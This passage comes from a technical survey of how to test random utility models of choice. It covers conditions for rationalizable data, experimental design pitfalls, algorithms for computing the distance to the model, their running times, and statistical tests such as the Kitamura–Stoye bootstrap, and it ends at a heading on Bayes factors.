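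These weights may be negative or fractional, but a list of trials can only include each choice a whole number of times. Stoye removes the negative weights by adding the same constant to all of them. Since the probabilities from each menu add up to 1, this raises the weighted sum by the same amount for the data and for every ranking, so the data's sum is still larger. A small enough adjustment then makes the weights rational while keeping the data's sum larger, and multiplying by a common denominator makes them whole numbers. Using these numbers as counts gives a list of trials that violates the axiom.

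Only finitely many of the infinitely many possible lists of trials need to be checked, one for each face of the polytope. Finding them all is as hard as listing the faces, so the axiom doesn't provide a practical checklist. It is still useful for reporting the result, since a single list of trials can prove that the data fail and a single population of rankings can prove that they pass. Readers can check either proof without repeating the search.

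### Alternatives whose frequencies are missing

Sometimes the analyst knows what was on the menu but can't see how often people chose certain alternatives. Ticket sales show how many people took the bus or the train, for example, but not how the rest divided between walking and driving. Kono and colleagues give the exact conditions under which such data are consistent with a random utility model, provided that whenever the analyst has data for a menu, they also have data for every larger menu.

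The first condition is that every Block–Marschak polynomial that can be calculated is nonnegative. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* gives an example showing that this condition is not sufficient. In the example, we always observe the frequencies of a and b but never those of c and d. If only one of c and d is on the menu, we can calculate its frequency by subtracting the observed frequencies from 1.

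| Menu | Share of a | Share of b | Total share of hidden alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d} | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| {a, b, c} or {a, b, d} | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| {b, c, d} | – | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {a, c, d} | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| {b, c} or {b, d} | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {a, c} or {a, d} | 2/3 | – | 1/3 |
| {a, b} | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |

All the polynomials for a and b are nonnegative. But the share of c rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when b is added to {a, c}, so no random utility model fits.

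The second condition detects this from the flows through the network. We know the flows for a and b, while those for c and d can take any nonnegative values that balance. Taken together, the nodes {a, c} and {a, c, d} have a known inflow of 1/6, from the removal of b, and a known outflow of 1/3, from the removal of a. No arrow for c or d enters this pair from outside, so the unknown flows can't make up the shortfall.

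In general, we form such a group by fixing the visible alternatives in its sets and choosing a family of combinations of the hidden ones. If the family includes a combination, it must also include every combination that contains it. Hidden alternatives can then carry flow out of the group but not into it, so the known inflow must be at least as large as the known outflow. Kono and colleagues prove that these balance conditions, together with the nonnegative polynomials, are sufficient.

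Analysts often avoid the problem by merging all the hidden alternatives into a single "outside option". In the example, a and b are then each chosen with frequency 1/3 when offered alone with the outside option, and 1/6 when both are available. These frequencies are rationalizable: a third of the population could rank the outside option first and a second, another third could rank the outside option first and b second, and the rest could rank the outside option last, evenly split between a and b as their first choice. The merged data pass the test because merging discards the menus in which only c or only d was available, and those menus contain the violation.

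### Consumer budgets

A consumer's budget allows infinitely many bundles of goods, but Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, reduce the test to a finite problem. They assume that consumers prefer more to less and therefore spend the whole budget, so every choice lies on a budget line (a plane or its equivalent if there are more than two goods). The budget lines divide each other into *patches* where they cross. All the bundles in a patch are affordable under the same other budgets, so buying any of them reveals the same preferences between budgets. The test needs only the share of consumers who choose from each patch, because random utility does not restrict how choices are spread within a patch.

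When two budget lines cross, each has a part where a consumer could afford the bundles under the other budget with money left over. If she buys in this part of the first line, she must prefer her purchase under the second budget, because she could have bought the first bundle and more under that budget. If she also buys in the corresponding part of the second line, the same reasoning gives the opposite preference, a contradiction. No consumer can therefore buy in these parts under both budgets. This means that the share of consumers who buy there under the first budget and the share who do under the second can add up to at most 1, so shares of 60% and 50% would refute the model.

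With three goods and three budgets that all cross, each budget can have four patches, which gives 64 combinations of choices. Removing those in which the choices from two budgets contradict each other leaves 27. Two of these still contain a cycle of revealed preference through all three budgets, so only 25 are consistent with a preference. These 25 combinations replace rankings as the corners of the polytope. The number of combinations grows quickly, and one of the data sets that Kitamura and Stoye analyze has 78 patches and 336,467 consistent combinations.

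### Designing the data collection

All these conditions compare choices from different menus, so they assume that nothing relevant changes except the menu. The most serious threat to this assumption is that people with different tastes may see different menus. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food-delivery platform with a sushi restaurant, *a*, and a pizzeria, *b*. Half the users rank *a* first and half rank *b* first. A second sushi restaurant, *c*, then joins, and everyone ranks it last. The platform's algorithm shows *c* to 90% of the sushi lovers but only 10% of the pizza lovers. Among users who see only *a* and *b*, 10% order from *a*. Among those who see all three, 90% do. Adding *c* therefore appears to make *a* nine times as popular, which would violate regularity, even though every user has a fixed ranking.

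Wang proves that no data can refute random utility if menus may depend on tastes in this way. We can always suppose that the people who took a given alternative from a given menu rank it above everything else. An experimenter can rule out this explanation by assigning menus at random.

If random assignment is impossible, recording how often each menu appeared helps. In the delivery example, each of the two menus appears half the time, and every user's order shows whether they prefer a to b. In total, exactly half the users prefer a to b. The share who would choose a from all three restaurants must be between 45% and 50%, because 5% of all users took a without seeing c and might have liked c better. These bounds assume random utility, so they can't test it, but they show that adding c would not have increased a's share.

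The population must also be the same for every menu. Suppose an experimenter shows each pair in a different city. Everyone in the first city has the ranking a, b, c and sees only {a, b}; everyone in the second has b, c, a and sees only {b, c}; and everyone in the third has c, a, b and sees only {a, c}. The triangle sum is then 3, the worst possible violation, even though nobody's preferences are circular. If the experimenter had shown all three pairs in every city and weighted the cities equally, the sum would have been 2. A change in the population over time can cause the same problem, so mixing the menus within each session is safer than finishing one before starting the next. In consumer data, people with different tastes may have different amounts to spend, and Kitamura and Stoye include a statistical correction for this.

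To test a single person, the experimenter must present each menu many times. Suppose that someone draws a new ranking for each choice, with the 40/30/30 probabilities, and faces each pair once. She will choose a over b, b over c and c over a with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29%, and make the three opposite choices with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 4%. Her choices will therefore form a circle about a third of the time, although she follows the model. Only repetition can distinguish her from someone who always chooses in a circle. The repetitions should be far enough apart, with other menus in between, that she doesn't simply repeat an answer she remembers.

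An alternative's position on the page or screen can also affect choices. If some people take whatever comes first, and a comes first in {a, b, c} but second in {a, b}, then adding c appears to make a more popular, which can lead to a false rejection of random utility. Randomizing the order separately for each presentation prevents this. Someone who always takes the first alternative will then choose each one equally often, which is consistent with random utility. Randomization also hides the position effect, so the experimenter should record the order and check for the effect separately.

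Researchers also have to decide whether people may answer "no preference". If they may, the model has to allow rankings with ties, and the test becomes much harder. Davis-Stober and colleagues report that, for pairs from five alternatives, the polytope has 75,834 faces when ties are allowed. With forced choice and strict rankings it has only 40, given by 20 triangle inequalities and 20 requirements that probabilities be nonnegative.

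Finally, each alternative must be the same thing on every menu. Suppose that everyone ranks omelettes first, then cereal A, then cereal B, then pancakes, and that the data record both omelettes and pancakes as "other breakfast". Suppose also that the shops stocking only cereal A are in places where people can get omelettes, so nobody there buys A, while the shops stocking both cereals are in places where the only other breakfast is pancakes, so everybody there buys A. Adding B then seems to raise the share of A from zero to 100%.

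Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2025), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, identify two conditions, either of which makes such grouping safe: nobody ranks an outside alternative between two members of a group, or the mix of members behind the label is the same for every menu. If neither condition holds, only two requirements remain testable: random utility must hold on menus without grouped alternatives, and adding a group to one of those menus must not raise the share of anything already there. An experimenter who changes the price, wording or quality of an alternative between menus should therefore treat each version as a separate alternative.

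### Pooling people

Few studies collect enough choices to test each person separately, so analysts usually combine people. If everyone faces the same menus the same number of times, the pooled frequencies are the average of the individual frequencies. The random utility polytope is convex, so if every person's choice probabilities lie inside it, the pooled frequencies do too, apart from sampling error. A violation in the pooled data that isn't due to sampling error therefore means that at least one person violates the model.

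If people have fixed rankings and each person answers every menu, sampling error can't produce a violation, because the distribution of their rankings fits the data. With a separate random sample for each menu, a violation can arise by chance. If people skip some menus, the mix of people differs between menus, and pooling their choices can create a violation, as it did with the three cities.

Pooling can, however, hide violations. If one person always chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, and another always does the reverse, every pair splits evenly and the triangle sum is 1.5. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) uses a dinner menu to show that violations can stay hidden even with complete data. Half the diners take chicken when offered chicken or steak, but switch to steak when frogs' legs are also available. The other half switch from steak to chicken. Nobody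 takes frogs' legs. Each diner violates regularity, but the pooled shares of chicken and steak are each 50% with or without frogs' legs. The data look the same as those from a population in which everyone ranks frogs' legs last and half prefer chicken to steak.

A population made up entirely of inconsistent choosers can go undetected like this only if their inconsistencies cancel exactly. If chicken instead gets 51% from both menus, at least 2% of the diners must be consistent. Only 49% take steak from the pair, so even if all of them switch to chicken on the full menu, at least another 2% of diners must take chicken from both menus. Caliari and Petri prove more generally that a population of entirely inconsistent choosers can match a random utility model only if the preferences in that model are sufficiently uncorrelated. A population in which only some people are inconsistent can match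 many more models, including any logit model and any random utility model that gives every ranking a positive probability. To find out whether particular people are consistent, an experimenter has to record each person's choices separately and collect enough of them to test that person individually.

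## Computing how far the data lie from the model

Because sampling error alone can push choice frequencies outside the random utility polytope, analysts need to know how far outside they lie as well as whether they fit. Writing p̂ for the observed frequencies, the *projection problem* is to find the rationalizable probabilities p that minimize

the sum of (p̂(x, D) − p(x, D))² over every observed menu D and every alternative x in D.

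The minimum is zero exactly when the data are rationalizable, and its square root is the distance from the data to the polytope.

In the altered version of the 40/30/30 example, choosers took a from {a, c} 35% of the time but from {a, b, c} 40% of the time. In the nearest rationalizable probabilities, both figures are 37.8%. Lowering a's share of the full menu by 2.2 points raises b's and c's shares by 1.1 points each. Regularity then requires b's share against a, and c's share against b, to rise from 30% to 31.1%. The minimum sum of squared differences is 1/360, or about 0.0028, so the distance is about 0.053. A population with 37.8% ranking a, b, c and 31.1% each ranking b, c, a and c, a, b produces these probabilities.

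Every extra menu adds terms to the sum, so distances are comparable only between data sets with the same menus. The distance also depends on how analysts weight the terms. They can, for example, give more weight to menus they presented more often.

### Why the problem is hard

With 18 alternatives there are about 6.4 × 10^15 rankings, and any of them could belong to the population whose choice frequencies are nearest the data. There are far fewer Block–Marschak polynomials, n·2^(n−1) for n alternatives or about 2.4 million for 18, but analysts can calculate them all directly only if they have observed every menu.

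Chang and colleagues prove that deciding whether data from an arbitrary collection of menus are rationalizable is NP-hard, which makes finding the distance NP-hard as well. Their proof uses the *linear ordering problem*, which was already known to be NP-hard. The problem is to find the ranking with the highest total reward, given a reward for placing each alternative above each other one. When the menus are all the pairs, the corners of the polytope are the rankings, so solving the linear ordering problem means maximizing a weighted sum of choice probabilities over the polytope. By a general theorem, a fast test of whether a point belongs to a suitable polytope gives a fast way to maximize weighted sums over it. Most of the proof is checking that the polytope for pairs is suitable. Smeulders, Cherchye and De Rock had proved a related result for consumer budgets in 2021.

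The result applies to incomplete data. When choices are observed only from pairs of alternatives, n alternatives give only n(n−1)/2 frequencies, but the computation required by the known exact methods can grow exponentially with n. With complete data, the number of frequencies itself grows exponentially with n, and calculating the polynomials takes little longer than reading the frequencies.

### Listing every ranking

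The most direct method is to list the choices each ranking implies and use a standard solver to find the population shares that best fit the data. Kitamura and Stoye do this for consumer budgets, using consistent combinations of patches instead of rankings. They work from the corners of the polytope because computing its faces from a long list of corners is impractical in high dimensions.

They also drop the requirement that the shares add up to 1. This doesn't change which data fit, because shares that reproduce the frequencies exactly must add up to 1, but it can change the distance when the data don't fit. In the example, the best unrestricted shares add up to 1.008, and the minimum falls from 0.0028 to 0.0026. Distances from two programs may therefore differ if only one program requires the shares to add up to 1.

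Listing every ranking works well for small problems, but Chang and colleagues calculate that with 13 alternatives, storing only the choices from pairs that each ranking implies, at one bit per pair, takes 60.7 gigabytes. With 14 alternatives, it would take almost a terabyte.

### Adding rankings one at a time

The nearest population never needs many rankings. Any point in a polytope of dimension d is a mixture of at most d + 1 corners, so for pairs from 18 alternatives, 154 rankings are always enough. Smeulders, Cherchye and De Rock use *column generation* to look for the useful rankings without listing the rest:

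1. Start with a few rankings.
2. Find the mixture of these rankings that is closest to the data.
3. Give each alternative in each observed menu a score, equal to its observed frequency minus its probability in the mixture. A ranking's score is the total for the alternatives it would choose, and a mixture's score is the weighted average of its rankings' scores.
4. Find the ranking with the highest score. This step is called the *pricing problem*. If that ranking scores higher than the mixture, add it and go back to step 2. If not, stop.

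Suppose we apply this to the altered example, starting with the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a. The closest mixture of these two rankings gives them shares of 53.3% and 46.7%. It gives zero probability to choosing c from {a, b, c} or {b, c}, and its squared distance from the data is 0.438.

| Ranking | Score with two rankings in the mixture | Score after adding c, a, b |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | −0.45 | 0.017 |
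| a, c, b | 0.15 | −0.006 |
| b, a, c | −0.82 | −0.039 |
| b, c, a | −0.45 | 0.017 |
| c, a, b | 0.95 | 0.017 |
| c, b, a | 0.62 | −0.006 |

The ranking c, a, b has the highest score, so we add it. The closest mixture of the three rankings is the population described earlier, with a squared distance of 0.0028. No ranking now scores above the mixture's score of 0.017, so the search stops.

To see why it is safe to stop, let p be the current mixture and q any other rationalizable probabilities. Expanding the square gives

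(distance from p̂ to q)² = (distance from p̂ to p)² − 2 × (score of q − score of p) + (distance from p to q)².

If the best ranking scores g more than p, then no mixture q can score more than g above p, because its score is an average. The last term is never negative. It follows that

current squared distance − 2g ≤ true squared distance ≤ current squared distance.

When g reaches zero, the current distance is exact. Before then, the two bounds show how much a further search could still change it.

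The projection also produces a proof that no random utility model can match the data. The final scores, weighted by the observed frequencies, add up to 0.0194, but no ranking scores more than 0.0167. By the averaging argument behind the Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference, no random utility model can score more than 0.0167 either.

Column generation reduces the storage needed but leaves all the difficulty in the pricing problem, which is the linear ordering problem when every menu is a pair. Smeulders and colleagues solve the pricing problem as an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each pair of alternatives x and y that records whether x ranks above y. Triangle inequalities on these variables rule out cycles, and further constraints make each menu's choice agree with the ranking.

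A quicker heuristic starts with one alternative, picks the others in random order, and inserts each where it raises the score most. It may miss the best ranking.

### Replacing rankings with flows

*An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models* (Turansick, 2025) avoids rankings by using the fact that incomplete data are rationalizable exactly when choice frequencies for the missing menus can be filled in so that all the Block–Marschak polynomials are nonnegative.

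The available statistical method, a bootstrap by Fang and colleagues, requires a problem made up entirely of equations in nonnegative unknowns. Turansick meets this requirement by treating the polynomials as the unknowns. Using the missing choice probabilities as the unknowns would instead give a large set of inequalities that involve the data, because each polynomial would mix known frequencies with unknown ones. Turansick's test looks for a nonnegative flow through the network of sets that gives the observed frequencies, as in the test for pairs, but it works for any collection of menus.

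For 15 alternatives, this requires a matrix with at most 245,760 rows to describe the problem, while a list of all the rankings would have about 1.3 trillion entries.

These equations only test whether an exact fit exists. To find the distance, we can allow the probabilities implied by the flows to differ from the observed frequencies and minimize the squared differences. Turansick compares the sizes of the matrices but gives no running times. Chang and colleagues solved the flow version of the projection problem in Gurobi, a commercial solver, on pairs from 18 alternatives. It took 4.5 hours, while column generation with an integer program took 4.4 seconds. With 19 alternatives, Gurobi didn't finish within 24 hours. So the smaller matrix doesn't by itself make large problems fast, at least in a general-purpose solver.

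### Algorithms that exploit the network

Chang and colleagues also treat the probabilities for unobserved menus as free variables, but they write algorithms specifically for the resulting problem. Only observed menus count toward the distance, so the free variables can take any values that make the complete set of probabilities rationalizable.

One of their algorithms keeps column generation but solves the pricing problem as a search for the best path through the network. This is a shortest-path problem with the signs reversed. It builds rankings from the bottom up. If x ranks directly above everything else in a set D, then x wins every observed menu that contains it and lies within D. Hence

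best score for D = the maximum, over x in D, of [best score for D without x + the total score of x in all observed menus within D that contain x].

With the first round of scores from the example, the best order for {a, b} puts a on top and scores 0.17. Placing c above both adds c's scores from {a, b, c}, {b, c} and {a, c}, which total 0.78. This gives 0.95, the score of the order c, a, b in the table. Orders of all three alternatives with a or b on top score at most 0.15.

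The calculation visits every set once, starting with the smallest. For 30 alternatives there are 155 million sets of size 15 alone, but the calculations for sets of the same size are independent, so a graphics processor can do many of them at once. With 35 alternatives, one pricing step takes about 7 seconds, compared with 2,067 seconds for the integer program.

The same idea works for consumer budgets. The sets then contain budgets instead of alternatives, and several arrows may connect the same two sets, one for each patch a consumer could choose at that point.

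The other main algorithm is a *splitting method*, which separates requirements that are hard to satisfy together. It keeps one list of choice probabilities that add up to 1 in each menu, and a separate list of polynomials that are nonnegative. At first the two lists are inconsistent with each other. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the choice probabilities for all menus that best agree with both lists.
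2. Update the lists. Replace any negative polynomial with zero, and adjust the probabilities so that they add up to 1 and stay close to the data.
3. Adjust the penalties for any disagreement that remains.

With 18 alternatives, Step 1 requires solving a system of equations with 2.4 million unknowns. Standard methods would be far too slow, but the structure that makes the polynomials faster to calculate can also be used to solve this system exactly, in time almost proportional to its size.

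If we stop the splitting method early, its probabilities may not be rationalizable, so we can't use their distance from the data to bound the data's distance from the model. Chang and colleagues repair the probabilities with essentially the traveler's rule used earlier for complete data, except that negative flows count as zero and the traveler picks an arrow at random if none has a positive flow. The repaired probabilities are rationalizable, so their distance from the data is an upper bound. One pricing calculation then gives a lower bound. Chang and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge as the rounds continue.

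### Running times

Chang and colleagues tested the methods on random choice frequencies, which no random utility model fits. Each program stopped once its squared distance was within 1% or 0.001 of the best value. The table shows the running times for 18 alternatives.

| Share of all choice probabilities observed | Column generation, integer program | Column generation, best path | Splitting method |
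|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only (0.013%) | 4.4 s | 0.04 s | 3.0 s |
| 0.1% | over 24 h | 0.21 s | 0.98 s |
| 0.3% | over 24 h | 0.41 s | 0.63 s |
| 0.5% | over 24 h | 0.65 s | 0.43 s |
| 1% | over 24 h | 1.2 s | 0.40 s |
| 10% | over 24 h | 12.6 s | 0.14 s |

The best-path method is faster when the analyst has few menus, and the splitting method is faster when there are many. With 18 or 20 alternatives, the splitting method becomes the faster one when the data include between 0.3% and 0.5% of all choice probabilities. For 18 alternatives, 0.5% is about 1,300 menus of average size. A third new algorithm, which applies splitting to the flows, was occasionally the fastest with few menus but became much slower as menus were added.

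The new methods ran on a workstation with one consumer graphics card, and the older ones on cluster nodes with 24 processor cores, so the running times reflect differences in hardware as well as algorithms. But when one method takes less than a second and another takes more than a day, the choice of machine matters little in practice.

For pairs, the older methods remain usable with more alternatives. The next table compares the best-path method with the faster of two older versions of column generation. One version uses only the integer program, and the other also uses the insertion heuristic. The "halfway" frequencies are the average of the random frequencies and an even split of every pair.

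| Alternatives | Random: best path | Random: older | Halfway: best path | Halfway: older | Even splits: best path | Even splits: older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.29 s | 2 min | 0.79 s | 43 s | 0.01 s | 0.12 s |
| 30 | 15 s | 58 min | 51 s | 1.8 h | 0.30 s | 0.17 s |
| 35 | 12 min | 55 h | 2 h | over 7 days | 14 s | 0.28 s |

The older methods are faster on the even splits with 30 or more alternatives. But even splits are about the easiest rationalizable case, since mixing any ranking equally with its reverse splits every pair evenly. The result doesn't show that the older methods would be fast on rationalizable data near the surface of the polytope. The halfway frequencies are closer to the model than the random ones, yet the best-path method took longer on them, so real data may also take longer than the random data did.

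With 20 alternatives and between 0.1% and 5% of all choice probabilities, the splitting method always finished within 15 seconds. The older methods usually failed to finish within a day, and the integer-program version ran out of memory at 5%. The heuristic version did better on a few of the denser problems, with a best time of 14 minutes.

Statistical tests take much longer because they solve the projection problem again for each of thousands of simulated samples. For a choice-overload experiment with 25 alternatives, 301 menus and 10,000 simulated samples, the best-path method took 25 minutes and the best older method took 57 hours. The advantage is smaller here because many of the simulated problems don't need an accurate solution.

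Memory limits how many alternatives the new methods can handle. With 32 gigabytes on the graphics card, the splitting method can handle up to 24 and the best-path method up to 35. Each further alternative roughly doubles the size of the network. The integer program doesn't have this memory limit, but it may take days to run.

### Choosing a method

The following recommendations combine these results with the sizes of the problems. The boundaries are approximate.

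| Alternatives | Menus | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | Any | List all the rankings (at most 40,320) |
| 9 to 12 | Any | Flows in a general-purpose solver |
| 13 to 20 | Pairs, no graphics card | Column generation with an integer program |
| 13 to 24 | More than about 0.5% of all choice probabilities | Splitting method |
| 13 to 35 | Pairs or few menus | Column generation with best paths |
| Over 35 | Pairs | Column generation with an integer program, which may not finish |

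If the data are complete and only a yes-or-no answer is needed, calculating the polynomials is enough.

If we can assume that everyone prefers x to y, perhaps because y is the same product at a higher price, we can make the problem smaller by deleting from the network every set that contains x but not y. This removes a quarter of the sets.

The computation is also easier when many of the alternatives never appear on a menu together. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldman and Rehbeck in which every menu paired one of 19 alternatives with one of 8 others. Once we fix a ranking of the 8, we can insert each of the 19 at its best position without considering the other 18. Pricing then takes about 6.9 million checks, while the full network for 27 alternatives has 1.8 billion arrows. In an experiment by Krajbich and colleagues, people chose between 50 goods and 6 amounts of money. If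 everyone ranks the amounts in the same order, 350 checks are enough, although 56 alternatives are far too many for the general method.

In every version of column generation, the last pricing step must be exact or come with a proven bound. Suppose that a ranking scores 1 point for placing a above b, 5 for b above c and 5 for c above a, and loses the same number of points for the opposite order. The best ranking is b, c, a, with a score of 9. If the insertion heuristic starts with a and b, it places a above b, and then no position for c gives a score above 1. If the current mixture scores 3, the program finds no improvement and stops too early. Random restarts make this less likely but can't prove that no better ranking exists.

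Stopping too early can only make the distance too large, because the program has searched only part of the polytope. For the original 40/30/30 frequencies, which fit the model exactly, a search that started with the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a and never found c, a, b would give a distance of 0.64 instead of zero. Such errors do not always favor rejection, because overstated distances in the simulated samples raise the threshold for rejecting the model. A sensible compromise is to use the heuristic to find new rankings quickly and to run an exact pricing step before accepting the distance.

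## Deciding whether a violation is more than sampling error

Suppose that people choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each 75% of the time. The triangle sum is 2.25, which exceeds the limit by 0.25. To judge whether chance could explain the excess, we compare it with its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in the sum. A choice frequency p̂ from m independent choices has variance p̂(1 − p̂)/m, and the variances of independent frequencies add up. With 100 choices from each pair, the standard error is

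√(3 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.075.

The sum is therefore z = 0.25/0.075 = 3.3 standard errors above the limit. An excess this large would occur in about 0.04% of experiments if the true sum were exactly 2, and less often if it were lower. With only 20 choices from each pair, the standard error is 0.168 and z is 1.5, which would be reached or exceeded about 7% of the time if the true sum were 2. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level rejects when z exceeds 1.645, so the same frequencies lead to rejecting random utility in the larger experiment but not in the smaller one.

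This test is valid only if the analyst picked the inequality before seeing the data. Five alternatives have 20 triangle inequalities, and the one that fits the data worst will often seem violated by chance. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of inequalities, which raises the threshold for z to 2.8. But for choices between pairs from six alternatives, there are 880 inequalities that the data could violate. The threshold then becomes 3.9, and even the larger experiment would no longer refute the model. For pairs from eight or more alternatives, nobody has a complete list of inequalities to test.

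### Why many inequalities are harder

We can test the inequalities jointly by asking whether the distance from the observed frequencies to the random utility polytope is larger than chance would produce. How large a distance chance would produce depends on where the true choice probabilities lie. If they are well inside the polytope, the observed frequencies will almost always be inside too, and the distance will be zero. If they lie on a face, the frequencies will fall outside about half the time. If they lie where several faces meet, the frequencies will fall outside more often, because violating any one of several inequalities is enough.

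The table shows how much this matters in the simplest case, where sampling errors are independent across inequalities. The statistic is the squared distance, measured in standard errors.

| Inequalities that hold with equality | How often the distance is zero | 5% threshold for the statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.71 |
| 2 | 25% | 4.23 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.44 |

We don't know which row applies, because we don't know the true probabilities. Always using the highest threshold would be safe, but it would miss many real violations.

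When a statistic's distribution is unknown, analysts often use the *bootstrap*, which means drawing new samples from the observed data and recalculating the statistic each time. The ordinary bootstrap fails here, partly because its resamples center on the observed data. In the opening example, the resampled sums would center on 2.25 rather than 2, so about half the resamples would violate the inequality by more than the original data did. The p-value would be about 0.5 however strong the violation. Shifting the resamples to center on the nearest rationalizable probabilities fixes this.

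The second problem remains after the shift. Suppose the true probabilities lie where two faces meet, and the sample violates the first inequality by two standard errors but satisfies the second by 1.5. The nearest rationalizable point is then on the first face only. Resamples around that point violate the second inequality 7% of the time, although new experiments would violate it half the time. The threshold is therefore too low, and the test rejects too often. A larger sample doesn't help, because sampling error still typically puts the sample about one standard error from the second face.

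The distance to the polytope has a kink at the polytope's surface, because it rises as we move outward but stays at zero as we move inward. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) proves that the ordinary bootstrap is reliable only where a function has no such kink.

### The Kitamura–Stoye test

Kitamura and Stoye solve the second problem by making the model slightly stricter before simulating from it. Inequalities that the data satisfy only narrowly then hold with equality in the simulation. The test has five steps:

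1. Calculate J, the total number of choices N times the minimized squared distance from the observed frequencies p̂ to the model. If J is zero, stop, because the data fit.
2. Tighten the model by requiring every ranking to have a share of at least τ/H, where H is the number of rankings and τ is a small number. Find the probabilities η in the tightened model that are closest to p̂.
3. Resample the choices to get new frequencies p̂*, and shift them to p̂* − p̂ + η. The simulated data now have the right amount of sampling error around probabilities that satisfy the model.
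4. Calculate N times the minimized squared distance from the shifted frequencies to the tightened model.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. Reject random utility at the 5% level if J exceeds 95% of the simulated values.

Here we compute the distance without requiring the population shares to add up to 1, so tightening doesn't require a list of rankings. If every ranking has the same share, the alternatives in each menu are chosen equally often, so the minimum shares together contribute τ/|D| to the probability of each alternative in menu D. We can subtract this amount from every frequency, find the closest point in the original model, and add the amount back.

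Kitamura and Stoye suggest setting τ to √(log m / m), where m is the smallest number of choices from any menu. This gives 0.21 for 100 choices and 0.08 for 1,000. As the sample grows, τ shrinks more slowly than the sampling error, so the tightening still accounts for inequalities that hold with equality. Because τ eventually shrinks to zero, inequalities that hold strictly stop affecting the threshold in large enough samples. Kitamura and Stoye prove that, in large samples and under mild conditions, the test falsely rejects at most 5% of the time wherever in the polytope the true probabilities lie.

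The analyst may give some frequencies more weight than others, but the distance must not contain products of errors in different frequencies. Otherwise, tightening may not make the narrowly satisfied inequalities hold with equality. Weighting each frequency by the inverse of its estimated variance is also risky, because an alternative that people almost never choose would get an enormous weight. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022), which applies the test to a laboratory experiment, avoids weights that depend on the data. Each subject faced several small menus, and the paper bases τ on the expected number of answers per small menu.

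Kitamura and Stoye checked the test by simulating consumers who face three budgets. A consistent consumer's favorite of her three purchases must be unaffordable under both other budgets. The shares of consumers who make such a purchase under each budget must therefore add up to at least 1. In one simulation the shares added up to 0.9, which violated this inequality but no other. The table compares the test's rejection rate with the rate we would expect from a z test of this one inequality.

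| Choices per budget | Kitamura–Stoye test | z test of the violated inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 35% |
| 200 | 54% | 55% |
| 500 | 86% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 99% |

The general test did almost as well as a test by someone who already knew where the violation was. In another simulation, where the true probabilities violated four inequalities by 0.10 to 0.19, it rejected the random utility model 93% of the time with only 100 choices per budget. When the true probabilities were on the surface of the polytope, it rejected the model 2% to 7% of the time with tightening, but too often without it.

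If we know all the inequalities, as we do with complete data, we can instead use a *moment-inequality test*, which leaves out any inequality that the data satisfy by a wide margin. In the simulation above, Kitamura and Stoye's version rejected 10% of the time with 100 choices per budget and 98% of the time with 1,000. They caution that the two tests' tuning parameters aren't directly comparable, so the gap between the tests in small samples may not hold in general.

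### The numerical delta method

Chang and colleagues use a different correction, the *numerical delta method* of Hong and Li. It leaves the model alone and enlarges the sampling errors. Let d(p) be the distance from p to the polytope and n the sample size. For each resample p̂*, calculate

D = [d(p̂ + ε√n (p̂* − p̂)) − d(p̂)] / ε.

The p-value is the fraction of resamples for which D is at least √n d(p̂).

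Setting ε to 1/√n would keep the errors at their natural size and give an ordinary bootstrap of the change in distance. Chang and colleagues set ε to n^(−1/3), which makes the errors n^(1/6) times as large, or about 3.2 times for a sample of 1,000. Dividing by ε then restores the original scale.

The sample satisfied the inequality discussed above by 1.5 standard errors. Ordinary resamples violate it 7% of the time. Making the errors 3.2 times larger raises this to 32%, much closer to the correct 50%. The enlarged errors still shrink as the sample grows, so an inequality that holds with slack in the population eventually stops affecting the test. When only one inequality is relevant, as in the opening example, the method gives the same p-values as the z test.

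The method needs only a program that calculates distances, so it works with any of the algorithms for the projection problem. It also saves computing time, because we only need to know whether the distance for the enlarged resample is at least 1 + n^(1/6) times the observed distance. Chang and colleagues stop each calculation once its upper and lower bounds are tight enough to tell. They count a resample in the model's favor if its bounds never get that tight, so an unfinished calculation can't cause a false rejection. *Is Complexity the Problem?* uses the same method to test a different set of inequalities on choice probabilities.

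### Likelihood-ratio tests

Psychologists more often use *order-constrained* tests, which compare how well the data fit with and without the inequalities. The statistic is

G² = 2 × the sum of (number of choices) × log(observed frequency / fitted probability),

where the sum runs over all menus and alternatives, and the fitted probabilities are the rationalizable ones that make the data most likely. In the opening example, these are 2/3 for each pair. With 100 choices per pair, G² is 9.8, and with 20 it is 2.0. Only one inequality holds with equality at the fitted point, so the threshold is 2.71, as in the first row of the earlier table. The p-values are about 0.001 and 0.08, close to those from the z test.

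The usual chi-squared threshold doesn't apply, because inequalities don't remove a fixed number of free parameters. The correct distribution is a weighted average of several chi-squared distributions, with weights that depend on which faces meet at the fitted point and at what angles. In 2009, Davis-Stober worked out how to apply this theory to choice models. *QTest* (Regenwetter, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2014) presents software that lets researchers without technical training run these tests. The software covers choices from pairs, and version 2.1 added Bayesian methods.

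In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, each participant chose 15 times from each of the ten pairs of five items. The researchers first checked the triangle inequalities and used QTEST only for participants whose choices violated one. This order is sensible because frequencies that satisfy all the inequalities can't lead to a rejection. A participant who chooses in the direction of a cycle 11 of 15 times for each of its three pairs violates a triangle inequality, but z is only 1.0. If they do so 12 of 15 times for each pair, z is 2.2.

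### Bayes factors

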